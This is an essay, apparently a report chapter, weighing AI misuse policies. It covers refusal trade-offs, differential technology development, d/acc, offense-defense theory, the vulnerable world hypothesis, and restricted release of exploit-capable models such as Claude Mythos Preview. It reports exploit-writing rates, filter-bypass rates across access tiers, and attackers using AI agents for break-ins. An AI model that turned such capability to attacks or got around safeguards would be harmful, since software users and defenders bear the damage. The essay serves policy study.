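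Phishing fails this test badly. Suppose that one persuasive email in 1,000 is a phishing attempt, that one attempt in 1,000 costs its victim $1,000, and that help with a legitimate email is worth 10 cents. The average phishing email then does $1 of harm, ten times the value of a legitimate one, but phishing is so rare that the Value Ratio is only 0.01. A model can't tell the two apart, so it would have to refuse both, and the Targetedness Ratio would be 1. The refusals would destroy 100 times as much value as the harm they prevented, and probably more, because criminals can write their own emails.

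Identifying AI-written emails after someone has sent them is also difficult. A detector that OpenAI released in 2023 recognised 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing, so it flagged AI-written text at only about three times the rate of human writing. Anderljung and Hazell propose that developers instead log suspicious requests, then investigate or restrict accounts that repeatedly make them. Logging barely reduces the value of legitimate emails, so its Targetedness Ratio is much higher than that of refusal.

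A rare catastrophe can give the opposite result. Suppose that one advanced virology request in 10 million comes from someone planning an attack, and that answering it adds one chance in 10,000 of an outbreak that does $100 billion of damage. Answering a malicious request then does $10 million of harm on average. If a legitimate answer is worth $10, the Value Ratio is 0.1, so refusing every virology request would still do more harm than good. A filter with a Targetedness Ratio of 190 would raise the product to 19, making it well worth using. There is no later defence here equivalent to email scanners, since nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. Anderljung and Hazell consider limits on a capability most justified when later defences are weak.

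The dollar figures and probabilities in these examples are all invented, and the one chance in 10,000 matters most. If the real chance were one in 10 million, the product would fall to 0.019 and the same filter would do more harm than good. No experiment, including the laboratory trial with 153 novices, has measured that chance. A developer that filters virology questions is therefore relying on its judgement about an unlikely event, and that judgement is easier to defend if the filter rarely stops a legitimate scientist.

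Hacking is harder to classify than phishing or virology. One successful intrusion can do far more harm than a phishing email, but defenders send large numbers of the same requests that attackers do, so a filter that examines only the text has a low Targetedness Ratio. Verifying users' identities can raise the ratio. If nine in ten of the legitimate users the filter would have stopped can prove who they are, the share of legitimate uses wrongly blocked falls by 90% and the ratio rises tenfold, as long as attackers can't pass the same check.

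## Proposals to build defences faster than attacks

Filters and identity checks protect people only until someone offers an equally capable model without them. Some researchers therefore accept that dangerous capabilities will spread, and try to change the order in which technologies arrive so that defences come first. For example, a vaccine is far more useful if it is ready before someone can make the virus in a garage than if it arrives two years later.

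### Changing the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this strategy differential technological development. He argued that nobody can completely ban a technology with large commercial potential if it needs no rare materials or big factories. With some technologies, such as machines that copy themselves in the wild, "even a single breach could be terminal". But governments and funders can influence how fast each technology develops. In biology, he wanted them to delay work on weapons and speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors.

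Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up also included surveillance, because it would help enforce regulations, and superintelligence, because a machine much smarter than people could help with other dangers. Many people who share his general aim would rather delay both.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. It recommends delaying risk-increasing technologies where possible and advancing those that reduce risk, which it divides into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors, gives examples in a chapter with almost the same title (*Differential Technology Development*). A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, like the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A defensive technology limits the harm without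 changing the risky technology, like seat belts in cars. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, like solar power in place of coal.

Solar power is also evidence that governments can speed up a useful technology. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so early subsidies that increase sales also make later panels cheaper. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about 11 per cent of its starting level.

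Sandberg reviews past bans and finds that none was completely effective. They worked best when the technology needed large, visible facilities or few people wanted it, and tended to fail when people could develop it cheaply and out of sight. Restraint is also harder when there are more developers. If 20 laboratories each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous project is safe, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Similarly, having more potential funders makes a defensive project more likely to go ahead, because it needs only one to agree.

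The strategy depends on people recognising which technologies are dangerous, and they sometimes get this wrong. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg considers the strategy less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. The strategy is therefore easier to apply to a particular vaccine or filter than to computing power or a general AI model.

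### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In a November 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, added a political aim. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving a small elite power over everyone else, which excludes much of the surveillance that Bostrom had favoured. Buterin called his version d/acc, which Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto* expands as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

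In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) pointed to progress on open-source vaccines and growing interest in indoor air quality. Ventilation and filters remove a virus from a room whether it came from nature or a laboratory. He also praised Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post on the social network X only if users who usually disagree with each other rate the correction helpful. Another of his examples is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that lets people prove, for instance, that they are over 18 without revealing their names.

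Clean air and open-source vaccines benefit people who never paid for them, so private investors tend to spend too little on them. Buterin has long promoted quadratic funding, which adds money from a common fund to small donations according to this formula:

total for a project = (√first donation + √second donation + …)²

Under quadratic funding, a project that gets $1 from each of 100 people receives (100 × 1)², or $10,000, while a project that gets $100 from one person receives only $100. The formula rewards broad support, though organisers have to scale the payments down when the fund is too small. One person with 100 fake accounts can cheat it, and popular projects may do better than important but obscure ones. In 2025 Vitalik Buterin favoured a newer scheme called deep funding, in which human jurors judge a sample of small questions about how much one project contributed to another, and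 AI models estimate the rest.

For the risks of AI itself, Buterin first proposed legal liability for users, deployers and developers. If that proved too weak, he would consider a "soft pause". ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) describes this as a mechanism in industrial hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. Large AI chips would stop unless international bodies renewed their approval each week. The bodies would have to approve every chip or none, which would prevent them from favouring particular companies. But a switch that can stop nearly all AI computing is highly centralised, which shows how hard it is to keep d/acc decentralised when the danger is AI.

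### When more effort on both sides favours defence

The case for speeding up defence is strongest if defenders eventually gain an advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to anyone who could fix them. It assumes that the two sides search independently and that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender finds it:

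usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender misses

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, the overlap grows fast enough that more searching leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, where an attacker can break through gaps in the front line unless the defending army is large enough to leave none.

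The software model makes simplifications that affect its results. It leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, so in practice defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but users can take weeks to install a fix, and GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders sooner than the table shows.

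Some contests may never reach the stage that favours defence. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting. On average, 5 missiles out of 10 get through, or 50 out of 100, so the ship keeps getting worse off if both sides buy more at the same rate. Defence wins in the long run only if the defender can cover nearly every route of attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the sky with interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They left phishing and attacks with pathogens to later work, so the software result does not show whether AI would favour attackers or defenders in those areas.

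### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

Researchers who publish a dangerous finding may help attackers, defenders or both. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain what determines who gains more. Publication most helps attackers who can use the method but could not have invented it, and does little for those who would have discovered it anyway or cannot understand it. Defenders gain if they did not already know of the danger, a good remedy exists, and they can get it to the people at risk.

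Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

Locks are harder to repair than software. In 2003 Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He knew of no simple and fully effective remedy except giving up master keys, and someone would have had to replace the locks in each building by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Knowledge of the attack is even less useful to defenders in nuclear engineering, because knowing how to design a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

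Human habits can be as hard to change as locks. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's useful and deeply ingrained habit of recognising one another by voice. A company can tell its staff to confirm payments by calling back, but nobody can quickly change the habits of everyone who might get a call from someone who sounds like their daughter. A program that detected artificial voices might require surveillance of calls, and would sometimes mistake real voices for artificial ones.

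Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, which could still justify publication. They were writing in response to GPT-2, and their examples mostly concern systems that imitate people. Their framework supports a more hopeful conclusion about AI systems that find software flaws, because defenders can patch those flaws if they have enough time.

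### Adapting society and warning defenders

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares AI policy to climate policy, where governments try to reduce emissions but also build flood defences. Limits on what developers build or release become less effective as training gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Bernardi and colleagues therefore ask what society can change if it assumes that an AI capability will exist and spread.

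One proposal groups measures by when they take effect. In its example, a criminal sends AI-written phishing emails to an arms manufacturer. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance). If the emails arrive anyway, staff training and a rule that two people must approve access to secret files reduce the chance of a theft (defence). If the criminal still gets in, false documents planted among the real ones make the stolen files less useful to a foreign buyer (remedy). The same method applies to attacks on power grids, where remedies include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair.

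The framework helps people find measures they might overlook, but it does not estimate how well any of them works. Adaptation also costs money, and much of it will come from hospitals, schools and small firms that did not create the risk. A school, for example, may not be able to afford precautions that are routine for an arms manufacturer.

Defenders can adapt sooner if they learn early what new models can do. Researchers proposed in 2024 that the United States set up a clearinghouse for this information, based on the private reporting of software flaws. Developers and independent testers would report a dangerous capability to a coordinator, preferably inside the government, who would pass the report to the agencies and companies able to respond. For example, if a developer discovered during training that a model could break into the control systems of power plants, the coordinator could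 alert the cybersecurity agency. The agency and the developer could then use the model to find the weaknesses and help operators fix them before the model's release.

Such a warning is useful only while attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. Defenders must also be able to act on it. A few months' notice may be enough to repair a program, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine. Companies may also hesitate to report a capability if doing so could delay a product or cause legal trouble, so the proposal combined stronger requirements on developers with legal protection for people who report.

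### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

All these proposals assume that a defence is possible. Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers technologies against which there might be no defence. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, but it cannot put a ball back or see the colour of the next one before drawing it.

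His main example is a nuclear weapon that anyone could make at home. Real nuclear weapons need rare material and expensive plants to refine it, but this was luck. Sandberg explains that nobody could have ruled out in advance that a clever arrangement of household ingredients would set off a chain reaction. If one person in 10 million would use such a weapon, that would be 800 people in a world of 8 billion, and a government would have to stop nearly all of them.

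Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually reach capabilities that will very probably lead to the devastation of civilisation, unless governments become much better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. Bostrom regarded its truth as an open question, but thought nobody should be confident that it is false.

This is a serious problem for the balance claim, whose supporters often cite the many benefits of earlier technologies. If one easy use of a new technology could end civilisation, it would end those benefits too. A long record of useful inventions would not show that the next one is safe, because every civilisation has such a record until it invents a technology that destroys it.

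Bostrom considered what it would take to survive such an invention. One possibility was a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones. Software would look for signs that the wearer was making a forbidden weapon and alert officers, who could intervene. He did not recommend building this system now and acknowledged that governments could abuse it.

One reply is that a government with a live view of every room could suppress any opposition, perhaps permanently. Bostrom's own 2002 list of existential risks included a repressive world regime. People would risk tyranny as soon as the system was running, while the weapon it was meant to prevent might never exist. The system would also have to work almost perfectly everywhere, since a single country that opted out could shelter the attackers. This is a strong argument against building the panopticon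 in advance, but it is weaker if someone has already invented the household bomb, because the alternative would then be destruction.

Another reply is that governments can often control something narrower than everyone's behaviour. Someone who wants to make a virus still needs DNA, equipment and skill, and companies can screen DNA orders without mass surveillance. Better ventilation and faster vaccines would also reduce the harm from any virus that got past screening. Buterin's d/acc in effect relies on such measures being enough. That is reasonable for many threats, but a black ball is by definition a technology against which ordinary defences fail, and neither side can show how likely such a technology is.

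The hypothesis therefore refutes the balance claim as a general rule, but it is little help in judging whether a particular AI model is safe to release. Most AI misuse, such as phishing, does limited harm each time, so it is reasonable to weigh the total harm against the benefits. A model that made it easy to start a pandemic would need a separate judgement, and its many ordinary uses should not be enough to justify releasing it.

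### Defences that help attackers

Defensive technologies can be dual-use. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "transferability" for how easily defensive knowledge can be turned into attacks. Their example is Grover, a program built to write fake news so that its makers could learn to detect it. When the researchers used the detector to discard the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Someone with a copy of the detector could do the same. Attackers could also use a tool that searches software for flaws.

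This objection weakens the distinction between defensive and risk-increasing technologies, but some defences are much harder to use for attack than others. Ventilation systems, mask stockpiles and backup power lines are of little use to an attacker, though a government might take more risks if it felt well protected. Funders could therefore give priority to defences with few offensive uses and restrict early access to the rest. Surveillance would rank low, because a government can use the same cameras against terrorists and journalists.

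### What had money or law behind it by late 2026

Governments have acted on this strategy most clearly in preparing encryption for quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break most of the public-key encryption that protects the internet. The American standards agency, NIST, published its first three standards for methods designed to resist such attacks in August 2024, before anyone was known to have built such a machine. US federal policy aims to complete most of the government's switch by 2035. This head start is limited because spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists.

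Legal support for early warning is piecemeal. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirements in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which is fairly close to the 2024 proposal. The EU requires developers to notify its AI Office when a model passes the computing threshold for systemic risk, although the threshold measures the computing used in training rather than a particular dangerous capability. The leading American developers agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. None of these arrangements guarantees that a warning will reach a hospital or a water company in time.

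Adaptation received much less public money. In 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million in grants for research on making society more resilient to AI, less than a large developer can spend on a single training run.

Buterin's movement relied on private money and volunteers. His biodefence fund, Balvi, started with $100 million from a cryptocurrency donation. Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) records a one-day summit on subjects ranging from biodefence to "physical resilience". Community Notes was already running when he began using it as an example, and the soft pause was still only a proposal.

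Software security had the most existing infrastructure for defence, because companies already had staff to receive reports of flaws, private channels for sharing them and ways to deliver fixes to millions of computers. It was also the first field in which an AI developer tried giving defenders a powerful model before everyone else.

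## Claude Mythos Preview and first access for defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that, by the company's account, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not put the model on sale. Under a programme described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws in that software before someone released an equally capable model without restrictions.

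### Why both sides want the same discovery

A security flaw is a mistake that lets someone do what a program's makers meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's files. A useful report of a flaw explains where the mistake is, what triggers it and what happens next. A programmer needs that information to reproduce the problem and write a repair, called a patch, and an attacker needs the same information to write an exploit, a program that breaks in through the flaw. Nobody knows how to build a search tool that finds flaws only for people who intend to repair them.

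Once a flaw has been found, the defender's work is easier to separate from the attacker's. Most defenders can write a patch without a working exploit, although an exploit proves that the flaw is real and shows how urgent it is. Until early 2026, AI models were much better at the defender's part. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 almost never produced a working exploit by itself. Starting from flaws in an old version of Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment.

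Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for that task. The same improvements made the model better at writing patches, so a developer that wanted a model that could write patches but not exploits would have had to give up some of the progress that made the model worth building.

### How people handled flaws before AI

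Most researchers who find a software flaw now follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately and publish after a deadline. The delay gives the maker time to write a patch before attackers learn of the flaw, and the deadline discourages the maker from doing nothing. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the usual deadline as 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the maker produces one sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the patch. Anthropic uses a shorter timetable for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

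Governments may want to keep some software flaws secret because their intelligence agencies use them to spy. In the United States, officials from several agencies decide case by case whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw. They follow the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. They consider how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence and how likely someone else is to find it.

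The National Security Agency used a flaw in Windows for years without telling Microsoft, until someone stole the agency's exploit. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the exploit in April. In May, a malicious program called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. Many organisations had not installed the patch, although it had been available for two months.

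Keeping a flaw secret is easier to defend if nobody else is likely to find it. A RAND Corporation study in 2017 estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a stock of secret flaws each year. AI may be raising that rate. In November 2026 the developers of OpenSSH, a program for controlling servers remotely, said they had seen several cases of a second researcher independently finding a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that they will therefore release fixes more often instead of saving them up. The same trend weakens the argument for governments to stockpile secret flaws.

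Governments also tried export controls. In December 2013, after reports that companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control technology for developing "intrusion software" and tools for making, delivering or operating it. When American regulators proposed a broad version in May 2015, security researchers objected that they might need an export licence to explain a flaw to a foreign company, because an explanation good enough for a repair could also help someone write an exploit. The United States dropped the draft and asked the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks, using the purpose of an exchange to distinguish defensive research from spyware because regulators had been unable to do so by technical content.

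### What Mythos Preview could do

In about a month of testing, Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash a machine. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

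The FFmpeg flaw was old, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Their more worrying finding was that engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and it could describe few of the results because more than 99 per cent of the flaws had no patch. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports so that people could later check that it had not altered them. Outside contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity estimate on 89 per cent of them. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found it stronger than its predecessors, but Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the model could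 not reliably carry out attacks on well-protected networks by itself.

Anthropic withheld the model because the company had no safeguards that would reliably stop the public from using it for attacks. In May it said that no other company had them either. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that rivals would probably catch up in 6 to 12 months. Withholding one model could not stop rivals from catching up, but it could give defenders some time.

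### How Anthropic chose the first users

Anthropic first gave access to organisations whose repairs would protect many other people. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, for example, the fix protects everyone who installs the update. The 11 launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software that most servers run. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

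In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet security requirements, because anyone who broke into a partner's systems might be able to use the model. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

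That is a sensible way to protect the most people with few accounts, but it gives a private company unusual influence over its customers' competitors. A security firm with the model can offer its clients something that a firm without it cannot. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be better suited to such work in the medium term.

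### Ten thousand flaws, and how many got fixed

By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 10,000 the partners had verified or patched.

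Anthropic did publish those figures for a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 apparent flaws there as high or critical severity. Human reviewers, most of them from six outside firms, had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

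The totals were much larger by autumn. On 6 October Anthropic said that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that its own open-source search had found 5,500 more by October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that more than 33,000 of these flaws were high or critical in severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports more than 9,300 patches, or about 7 for every 100 flaws.

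The October figures come from a survey that produced only 33 reports, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that organisations sorted their findings in different ways. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic thinks the true effect was at least five times larger. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because most of the partners' findings are confidential.

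As of 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers and knew of 629 patches. It had sent 3,225 of the reports, nearly two-thirds, without outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for every finding.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined the ledger in which Anthropic records individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he counted 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates, 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn, and only 217 marked as fixed. The article does not explain why the dashboard lists 629 fixes. Both figures are small compared with the number of reports.

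Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of the reviewed findings were real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The rate for individual projects can be much lower. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. He judged that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as low severity. As a well-tested program, curl may be untypical, but Stenberg still had to spend time on every false report.

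### The race against the next model

Suppose that defenders must patch 10,000 flaws and can patch 100 a week. They would need almost two years. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability. A rival model with that lag would arrive after roughly 17 to 30 weeks. By then defenders would have patched 1,700 to 3,000 flaws, and at least 7,000 would remain.

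Real patch rates vary enormously. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of every severity as of 22 May. By 2 November, the number of patches had risen by 532 to 629, an average of about 23 more a week. Over the same period, Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by 3,491, more than six for every new patch.

Microsoft is fixing flaws much faster. A year ago it fixed about 100 a month. It fixed 206 in June 2026 and 570 in July, according to Harper's *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes*. It then fixed 974 in September (HotHardware, *Microsoft Smashes Patch Tuesday Record With 974 Security Fixes*), more than 1,400 in October (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026) and 1,093 in November, an average of about 265 a week over those three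 months. Microsoft credits AI with finding many of these flaws but has not published how many Mythos models found.

| Patch rate | Flaws per week | Time to patch 10,000 | Patched in 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 100 | 100 weeks | 1,700 to 3,000 |
| Open-source projects, on Anthropic's reports | 23 | 435 weeks | 400 to 700 |
| Microsoft, September to November | 265 | 38 weeks | 4,600 to 8,100 |

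At Microsoft's rate, defenders would fix about half to four-fifths of the flaws before the rival arrived, compared with less than a tenth at the open-source rate. The open-source rate matters to Microsoft's customers too, because commercial products contain a lot of open-source code.

If the 9,300 patches reported in October took the six months from April, partners and open-source projects together patched about 360 flaws a week. At that rate, they would need almost seven more years to patch the rest of the 135,000 flaws. This estimate leaves out new discoveries, which have so far arrived much faster than patches. The true patching rate may well be higher, since the survey was incomplete and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

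The sum also treats every flaw as equally dangerous, which makes the defenders' position look worse than it is. A company that patches its most exposed software first may remove most of the risk with the first thousand repairs. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra pointed out in October that the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws that year to its list of flaws attackers have used, out of more than 4,000 that Microsoft had fixed. But defenders learn which flaws belong on that list only after an attack.

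Users also have to install each patch, and large companies often test updates first because a faulty one can break other software. Other parts of the repair system are under strain too. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that the software company Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly security updates, and that the American standards agency NIST stopped adding its own analysis to every publicly reported flaw. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish checking them.

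### OpenAI releases the model and holds back the hacking

The next rival was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a closed model that OpenAI also restricted. On 1 September, OpenAI said it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety rules, one way a model could reach that level was by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The rollout began on 3 September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

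Anthropic had withheld the whole of Mythos Preview, even from people who wanted it for accounting or chemistry. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a narrower restriction. OpenAI released the model first to selected organisations and planned to include ordinary paying customers within days, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers got the full hacking ability, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Axios reported in June that OpenAI had used a similar two-tier system for earlier models.

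OpenAI's method prevents much less legitimate use, but its safety depends on filters that millions of people can try to defeat. Anthropic had already moved toward this method in June, when it released Fable 5 to the public but restricted Mythos 5.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most security work, and that approved users can apply for fewer blocks:

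| Level | Who can apply | Extra work allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, small security firms, open-source maintainers, individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Analysing malicious software, investigating break-ins, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Specialized Access | A few organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Tests of power grids, flight systems, bank transfers and similar systems |

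Anthropic tested the access levels by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated hacking operations, five times each. Without approval, filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, the filters stopped 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34, about the same share as with no safeguards. Anthropic therefore depends on checking applicants and monitoring them at that level. The test did not measure how often the filters block honest defensive work.

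Defenders still had a head start after Astra arrived, because OpenAI kept its safeguards on. An equally capable open-weight model would end that head start, and Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind.

### Whether attackers or defenders have gained

Attackers have begun to benefit. In May 2026, Google reported the first known case of hackers using AI to discover and exploit a zero-day, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The flaw would have let them get past two-factor authentication, the second check many services add to a password. The think tank expects spyware companies to benefit especially, because they need a steady supply of zero-days and previously had to hire rare experts to find them.

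In November, Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant reported that attackers were letting AI agents carry out whole stages of real break-ins. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) adds that at least one operation could turn a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. Each patch can therefore endanger people who are slow to install it, and defenders are publishing far more patches than before.

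The overall figures are less alarming. By November 2026, software makers and researchers had registered about 95,000 flaws, but the American cybersecurity agency CISA had added only 217 to its list of flaws that attackers have used (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In August, Garrity told Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. In September, The Record's UK editor, Martin, found that software makers had issued patches at record rates without a comparable rise in attacks (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

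Possible explanations are that defenders are repairing the right flaws in time or that attackers are slow to adopt new tools. Many attackers also don't need new flaws. For example, patching would not have stopped a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February 2026 to break into devices with stolen passwords. The attack worked because the devices' owners had chosen weak passwords and had not turned on two-factor authentication.

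The figures also omit attacks that nobody has noticed yet. A suspected Chinese espionage group used a zero-day in VMware vCenter, a program for managing servers, from at least early September until Broadcom released a patch more than two months later. Broadcom owns VMware and was a Glasswing launch partner. It has not been reported whether Broadcom had searched vCenter with a Mythos model, but the case shows that early access did not guarantee that a partner would find a flaw before attackers did.

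Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that attackers can adopt AI more freely than defenders. An attacker's software gets a clear signal of whether a break-in worked. A defender often cannot tell whether a precaution prevented an attack or no attack was coming. Defenders also work on systems that people are using. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a defender's AI agent that wrongly blocks a hospital's network may do as much damage as an intruder. Someone therefore has to approve each important action, which slows defenders down.

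Chismon's argument is strongest for defending a live network. It applies less to finding flaws before a product is released, when a wrong guess harms nobody and a programmer can test the repair. Glasswing concentrated on that kind of work, such as Mozilla's 271 repairs. Once the product is in use, installing its patches brings back the problem he describes.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* in November 2026. The report finds that AI can magnify attacks and also improve defences, but it reaches no overall verdict. GAO notes that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing either ability in generative AI, so a claim that one side is ahead rests on indirect signs such as patches and known attacks. One of the report's 16 options for policymakers is a rule that a human must authorise any consequential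 action that an AI security tool starts.

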